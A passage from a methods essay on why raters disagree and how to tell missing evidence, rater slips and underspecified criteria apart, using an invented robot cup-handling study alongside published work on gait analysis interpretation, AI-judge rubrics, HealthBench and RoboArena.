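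Chew and colleagues used a dataset that suggests a way to tell such raters apart. Four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences on whether one followed from the other, and explained their labels. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label has either made a mistake by their own standard or changed their mind, while one who stands by it and rejects a colleague's probably interprets the pair differently.

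For the cup, a rater could review two answers: "careful, because nothing spilled" and "not careful, because the cup has a dent". If the rater accepts both, that suggests they think the question allows either reading. The experimenter should also ask whether the rater had noticed the dent before reading the answers, since a colleague's explanation may reveal something they missed.

Chew and colleagues propose analysing who accepts whose answers. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, some items are probably hard for everyone, and it is reasonable to assume a single correct answer. If some people regularly accept one another's answers but reject other people's, they probably share an interpretation. For example, raters who care only about spills would form one group and raters who care about dents another.

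The results also show why studies should report repeat consistency for each person, since an average across the panel could easily hide one erratic rater. The rate at which annotators rejected their own labels varied greatly between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19 on the model's log-odds scale) and hardly at all between items (0.05), though four people are too few to estimate the spread between annotators well.

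### What a plateau supports

Every explanation considered so far can produce a plateau, so the plateau alone doesn't show which one is correct. If an unclear criterion and raters overlooking a dent would each produce a plateau nine times in ten, seeing one doesn't change the relative odds of the two explanations.

In the cup study, adding the sensor records changed agreement by no more than five percentage points for these raters, episodes and wording. Trained technicians might have made better use of the force trace, and the trace might have been more informative in a set of episodes with more hard grips. The plateau also doesn't prove that force was irrelevant, because raters who share a mistaken assumption can correct many verdicts without agreeing more often.

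The checks narrow down the possible causes. Suppose they gave these results in the cup study.

| Check | Invented result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats after seven weeks | Repeat consistency of 0.95 | Slips cause little of the disagreement |
| Cup strength reported to new raters | Agreement unchanged | Cup strength was not the missing fact |
| Control question about force | 98% correct | Raters can read the force trace |
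| Markers at key moments | Agreement unchanged | Raters had not overlooked those moments |
| Second panel of trained technicians | Same agreement | The first panel's lack of skill was not the main cause |
| Choosing the more careful of two episodes | Two groups with different rankings | The groups differ in more than their thresholds |
| Reviewing each other's reasons | Each group rejects the other's | Each group has a settled reading |

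Together, these results would be good evidence that the raters know the same relevant facts but apply at least two readings of "carefully". An untested fact could still matter, and each finding that agreement was unchanged needs its own equivalence test. Several causes may also operate at once, and even here slips account for about a fifth of the disagreement.

Raters can settle on two different readings of a criterion even when it is clear. For example, if any lasting dent counts as careless under the instructions, raters who consider only spills have misread the rule. To establish that the criterion is underspecified, the experimenter has to show that its wording permits both readings. The more direct test is to change the wording while keeping the evidence fixed.

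A criterion is *intrinsically underspecified* if neither more facts nor a more careful reading would settle it, so somebody has to decide what it should mean. A plateau in agreement is even weaker evidence of that. The instructions might say elsewhere that the robot is serving drinks to customers, which would give raters a reason to count a dented cup as a failure. The experimenter could start to argue that the instructions don't contain an answer only after careful readers had looked for such a reason and found none.

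## Testing the criterion by changing its wording

If "carefully" seems unclear, an experimenter can write a more detailed version of the criterion and see whether raters agree more. But the new version may mention facts that raters can't see on video, so the effect of rewording depends on the evidence they have. It is therefore safer to vary both the wording and the evidence.

### Crossing evidence with wording

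The simplest two-factor design has four groups of raters, who all judge the same episodes. Each group gets a different combination of wording (short or detailed) and evidence (front video or full state). Each person should see only one wording, because reading one could affect how they apply the other.

For the peg, the short wording is "the peg is fully seated" and the detailed one is "the tip of the peg is within 0.5 mm of the bottom of the hole". For the cup, the short wording is "the robot handled the cup carefully". The detailed one is "no water left the cup, the cup has no lasting dent, and the gripper force never went above 5 newtons". Suppose raters agree as follows.

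| Criterion | Short wording, video | Short wording, full state | Detailed wording, video | Detailed wording, full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully seated | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Carefully | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

For the peg, the full state raises agreement by 0.26 with the short wording and 0.25 with the detailed one. The detailed wording adds only 0.02 on video and 0.01 with the full state. The raters disagreed mainly because they didn't know the depth, and they already had much the same idea of "fully seated", at least for these pegs.

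For the cup, neither change alone increases agreement much. With the short wording, showing raters the full state adds 0.04, because they learn the force but still differ about whether it matters. With video, the detailed wording adds 0.03, because raters know the force limit but can't see whether the robot kept to it. Making both changes adds 0.25.

An experimenter who tested only the short wording would see agreement rise from 0.66 to 0.70 when force readings were added, and might conclude that force has little to do with careful handling. Yet the same readings raise agreement by 0.22 under the detailed wording, because raters then know how to use them. An experimenter who tested the detailed wording only on video could make the opposite mistake and give up on a useful rule.

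It is tempting to ask what share of the disagreement comes from the evidence and what share from the wording. For the cup, the answer depends on the order of the changes. If the full state comes first, it accounts for 0.04 of the total rise of 0.25, or 16%. If it comes second, it accounts for 0.22, or 88%. A more useful figure is the interaction, which is how much more the full state helps with the detailed wording than with the short one:

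(0.91 − 0.69) − (0.70 − 0.66) = 0.18

For the peg, the same calculation gives −0.01. An interaction is harder to measure than a single difference because it combines the errors of four groups. If those errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a difference between two groups, so measuring it equally well takes roughly twice as much data per group.

A detailed wording can also raise agreement simply because it leads to the same answer for every episode. If the force limit were 1 newton, the robot might exceed it in every episode, and raters with the force readings would agree perfectly by always answering no. The study should use a limit that the robot exceeds in some episodes but not in others, and should report how many episodes passed in each group.

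Longer instructions may also raise agreement just by making people more careful. To check this, another group can read a wording of the same length that clarifies only undisputed points, such as when the task begins and which object is the cup. If agreement rises just as much, the rule about force wasn't responsible.

### Rival wordings

Even with these checks, higher agreement under a detailed wording doesn't prove that the original wording was underspecified. The added detail may only have reminded people of something the original already implied. A stronger test is to give separate groups different detailed wordings, each a fair reading of the original.

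Suppose three groups judge the same 100 episodes with the full state. The first group gets the original criterion, "the robot handled the cup carefully". The second gets a spill rule, "no water left the cup", and the third gets a force rule, "the gripper force never went above 5 newtons". The two rules give the same verdict in 42 episodes. In the other 58, the robot gripped with more than 5 newtons but spilled nothing, so the episode passes the spill rule and fails the force rule.

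| Wording | Agreement, 42 episodes where the rules match | Agreement, 58 episodes where they conflict | Agreement, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Spill rule | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Force rule | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Agreement is high under each rule, but the two groups give opposite verdicts on 58 episodes. If both rules are fair readings of the original criterion, it didn't specify which one to use.

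The first row supports this, because people using the original wording disagree mostly where the rules conflict. If 60% of them think "carefully" is about spills and 40% think it is about force, two raters agree on about 52% of those episodes. That is enough to lower overall agreement to 0.70, the figure in the earlier table for the short wording with the full state.

If the first row had shown nearly everyone using the original wording giving the same verdicts as the spill group, the wording would still have allowed more than one reading, but nearly all the raters would have chosen the same one without help. The developer might then keep the wording for these raters, though others could read it differently.

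The test depends heavily on whether the rules are fair readings of the criterion. "The cup is red" would also produce high agreement and different verdicts, but we would learn nothing about "carefully" from it. The experimenter could ask people who haven't seen the episodes whether each rule is a reasonable reading of the original criterion. Including a few poor rules, such as "the arm moved in a straight line", would show whether these people accept any rule they are given. The experimenter should also ask whoever wrote the criterion, but shouldn't rely on that answer alone, because people sometimes intend things that their words don't convey.

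Almost any criterion can be read in more than one way. "The tip touches the bottom" and "the tip is within 0.5 mm of the bottom" are both fair readings of "fully seated", but they conflict whenever a peg stops 0.3 mm short. If that happens in two episodes out of 100, it will hardly affect agreement. A study should therefore report how many episodes get a different verdict when the wording changes, and how common such episodes are in the robot's everyday work.

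### Shared meaning or convention?

Raters often agree more after they get a rubric (a written scoring guide), go through training or discuss difficult cases. They may have discovered what they all meant, or they may have adopted a rule that none of them held before. Agreement can rise equally in either case, so the rise alone doesn't show which happened. For example, one guideline from Chen and Zhang's discussion groups, that antonyms are similar, looks more like a new rule than something the raters had meant all along.

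To find out whether discussion reveals a rule people already shared or creates a new one, the experimenter can have several groups discuss the criterion separately and then judge the same new episodes. If the groups arrive at the same rule, they probably shared it from the start. If each group agrees internally but differs from the others, each has probably created its own convention.

Clinical gait analysis offers a natural comparison of this kind. Specialists examine detailed measurements of how a patient walks, discuss them and recommend treatment. Schwartz and Georgiadis (2025) report in *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* that research has found only moderate reliability between centres but more consistent interpretation within a single centre. Specialists at one centre may therefore share their own habits of interpretation. They may also have had similar training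 and seen similar patients, so the comparison can't show that talking to each other made them agree.

Schwartz and Georgiadis warn that a centre's consistent practice may not be based on evidence or be best for patients. In one of their examples, surgeons had recommended an operation to rotate the thigh bone for patients whose thigh bone was too twisted on examination but whose feet pointed in a typical direction when they walked, and the results were clearly poor.

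The difference between centres may be smaller than it used to be. Rethlefsen, Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *Update on the reliability of gait analysis interpretation in cerebral palsy*, had two experienced surgeons from different institutions review data from 67 patients. The surgeons agreed 66% to 90% of the time on whether a patient had a particular problem and 72% to 90% on whether to recommend a particular treatment. The researchers conclude that interpretation can be reliable across institutions. That conclusion seems generous, since kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.12 to 0.52, and both surgeons worked in the same state.

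MedBound Times' *New Data Find Strong Reliability in Gait Analysis Interpretation* (2026) describes preliminary results from a larger study, still under way, in which doctors at nine institutions reviewed the same five cases. They agreed more than 60% of the time on every gait variable, and 85% of the time on whether to lengthen the calf muscle. The senior author, Robert Kay, credits years of better standardisation and training. The study doesn't test that explanation. Even if it is right, the training may have taught doctors to recognise what matters, or it may have spread one convention to more hospitals.

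Missing evidence can matter a great deal in this field too. Aetna's *Gait Analysis and Electrodynogram*, a health insurer's summary of research, describes a study of surgeons planning operations for a foot and ankle deformity. Agreement between the surgeons rose from 0.34 to 0.76 after they received the gait analysis, though some of the rise may have come from planning each operation a second time.

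Unlike people rating whether a robot acted "carefully", gait specialists can check how patients walk afterwards. Schwartz and Georgiadis simulated a stricter rule that allowed the thigh-bone operation only when past practice favoured it and their model predicted a worthwhile improvement. The model predicted that the share of limbs operated on would fall from 26% to 15%, while the average improvement in treated limbs would rise from 6 to 12 points on a gait scale. A robot developer could similarly compare the spill and force rules by checking which one better predicts whether the cup leaks later, but someone would first have to decide that leaks are the outcome that matters.

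### Rubrics for AI judges and doctors

Gupta and Chandwani (2026) tested how rewriting a rubric affects agreement between AI judges. In *LH-Bench*, three AI models scored 92 attempts by AI agents to turn a graphic design into a working website. The judges' agreement (average kappa) was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with four written by experienced engineers. The engineers' rubrics referred to events that a judge could find in the record of the agent's work, such as the agent setting up a file of colours and styles before building the page.

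Naming observable events may well have helped, but the new rubrics were also fewer and covered different things, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The figures show only that the judges agreed more, which doesn't establish Gupta and Chandwani's conclusion that better rubrics produce better judges.

A human expert also rated the websites. For individual attempts, kappa between the expert's ratings and the scores based on the engineers' rubrics was 0.06. This may be partly because the expert looked at finished pages, while those rubrics covered how the agent had worked. But a separate AI judge also scored the finished pages, and its kappa with the expert was only 0.08. The expert and the AI judges agreed on which of the three agents was weakest on average.

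Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a better controlled test. Five AI judges graded news summaries, chatbot replies and answers to medical questions. The researchers divided each rubric into clauses and picked the ones the judges disagreed on most. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote these clauses without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random.

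For news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges by 0.069 compared with the original rubric and by 0.074 compared with the control. The judges' scores came no closer to those of human experts, with the rank correlation between the two changing by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). For the other two kinds of text, neither form of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria for an effect. Only about 15% of the medical cases involved a rewritten criterion, so any effect there would have been hard to detect.

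Han and Kim suggest that the model may have rewritten an ambiguous clause to fit one consistent reading, but not the one the experts held. Similarly, if an experimenter gave raters the force rule when the developer cared only about spills, the raters would agree more with each other, but they would be judging force instead of spills. Han and Kim's suggestion is only a possible explanation, since the study didn't test which reading the experts had in mind. The study also didn't include an equivalence test, so agreement with the experts may have changed slightly.

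Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using human ratings or the original instructions to decide how to resolve them. This approach also suits robot studies, where raters' disagreements can show that the criterion needs a rule about dents but not what that rule should be.

Precise wording can also cause new errors. One medical criterion was met only if the answer did not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply made up of questions failed this test, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. People might make the same mistake with "the robot did not mishandle the cup", so a positive wording is safer.

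The medical cases came from HealthBench, a dataset in which doctors graded AI-written answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors, each on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between the criteria explained 15.8% of the variance in verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether doctors disagreed.

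The analysis compared different criteria and never reworded the same one, so it doesn't show that wording matters little. A vague word may also cause disagreement only in certain cases. In the invented cup study, people disagree about "carefully" in the 58 episodes where the spill and force rules conflict, but not in the other 42. You couldn't predict which episodes they would disagree about just from knowing that the criterion was "carefully".

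### When evaluators choose their own basis

Some robot evaluations leave the criterion open on purpose. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons between pairs of robot control programs. For each comparison, an evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran both programs without knowing which was which, and gave each a progress score from 0 to 100. The evaluator then chose the better program by their own criteria and explained the choice.

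In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. Either the two scores were equal and the evaluator still preferred one program, or the preferred program had the lower score. In one comparison, both programs took an object out of a bowl. The evaluator preferred the one that put it on the table beside the bowl, which seemed more natural. Other evaluators favoured a program because it succeeded at the first attempt or moved more decisively.

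These evaluators had set up the scene and run the robot themselves, so missing evidence is not an obvious explanation for the mismatches. More likely, they judged performance on more than progress. They may have done so in more than 11% of comparisons, since someone can prefer the higher-scoring program because it was also faster.

But the 11% doesn't measure how often people disagreed with each other, because only one evaluator judged each comparison. If that person preferred the faster program, we can't know whether a colleague would have preferred the gentler one. From a single rating, we can't tell whether the choice reflects the programs' performance, the evaluator's taste or a mistake. Collecting thousands more comparisons in the same way wouldn't solve this, because each would still have only one rating.

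One evaluator per comparison is reasonable for ranking programs, which was the aim, because differences in taste may largely average out. To study agreement, researchers could show the stored recordings to several new raters. They could ask one group which program made more progress, another which moved more efficiently, and a third which was better. If raters within each of the first two groups agreed, but the two groups often chose different winners, that would be evidence that "better" doesn't specify whether to judge by progress or efficiency. The recordings might not show everything that the original evaluators saw.

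### When is a criterion intrinsically underspecified?

Suppose independent readers accept both the spill rule and the force rule as fair readings of "carefully". They find nothing in the instructions that favours either, and the author says they never considered force. The criterion can then be called intrinsically underspecified, because more evidence seems unable to settle the disagreement. Somebody has to decide whether force matters, and until they do, neither group of raters is wrong.

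Experts need to say what makes a case ambiguous. In HealthBench, doctors had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in each medical question. If the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds that graders disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. If the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, the odds were almost the same, at 1.01 times. Perhaps doctors who know that medicine has no settled answer can still agree that a good reply should admit this. The labels don't separate missing context from ambiguous phrasing, and the two together explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

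A more serious objection is that skilled raters may share a standard they can't put into words. Experienced waiters might agree about which cups the robot handled carefully but give poor or conflicting rules when asked to explain. The spill rule and the force rule could then be two bad descriptions of one standard, so the conflict between them wouldn't show that the standard was unclear.

People can follow a standard that nobody has written down. Schwartz and Georgiadis's centre had no formal record of its standard practice, so they trained statistical models on the centre's past decisions for 2,090 patients. The models had a balanced accuracy of 73% to 90% in predicting whether a limb had undergone each of 12 kinds of surgery, where guessing would give 50%. The surgeons' decisions therefore followed a pattern, but it could be a local convention because the data came from one centre.

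A standard can also go unstated because nobody has asked for it. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators read requests to an AI model and listed what a good answer would need before seeing any answers. They included requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. AI judges picked the answer that people preferred about 27 percentage points more often when they used these lists than when they wrote their own.

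This suggests that people share expectations that AI models often miss, and the study is good evidence that people leave some of their standards unstated. It is very weak evidence that people have standards they can't state, because the annotators could state their expectations when asked, and a senior reviewer removed any requirements that seemed subjective or ambiguous.

A developer can test this objection by giving only the word "carefully" and the full state to waiters who trained in different places and have never discussed the criterion. If waiters share a standard, they should agree, even on the 58 episodes where the spill and force rules conflict. If they do agree, the word is clear enough for waiters, and the developer could hire them as raters without writing a better rule. If waiters agree only with colleagues from the same restaurant, they are probably following their restaurant's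 own convention.

If the waiters are as divided as everyone else, the objection becomes much weaker, though some other group of skilled people might still share a standard. Anyone who claims that a criterion is intrinsically underspecified should therefore state which instructions the claim covers and which raters the experimenter tested.

Even if the waiters agreed closely, they might all be reacting to the speed of the arm, which could have little to do with why the developer wants careful handling. The experimenter could show them simulated episodes that differ in only one respect, such as speed, force or a dent, to find out which facts change their verdicts. The developer could then see whether the waiters' standard is the one the robot needs to meet.
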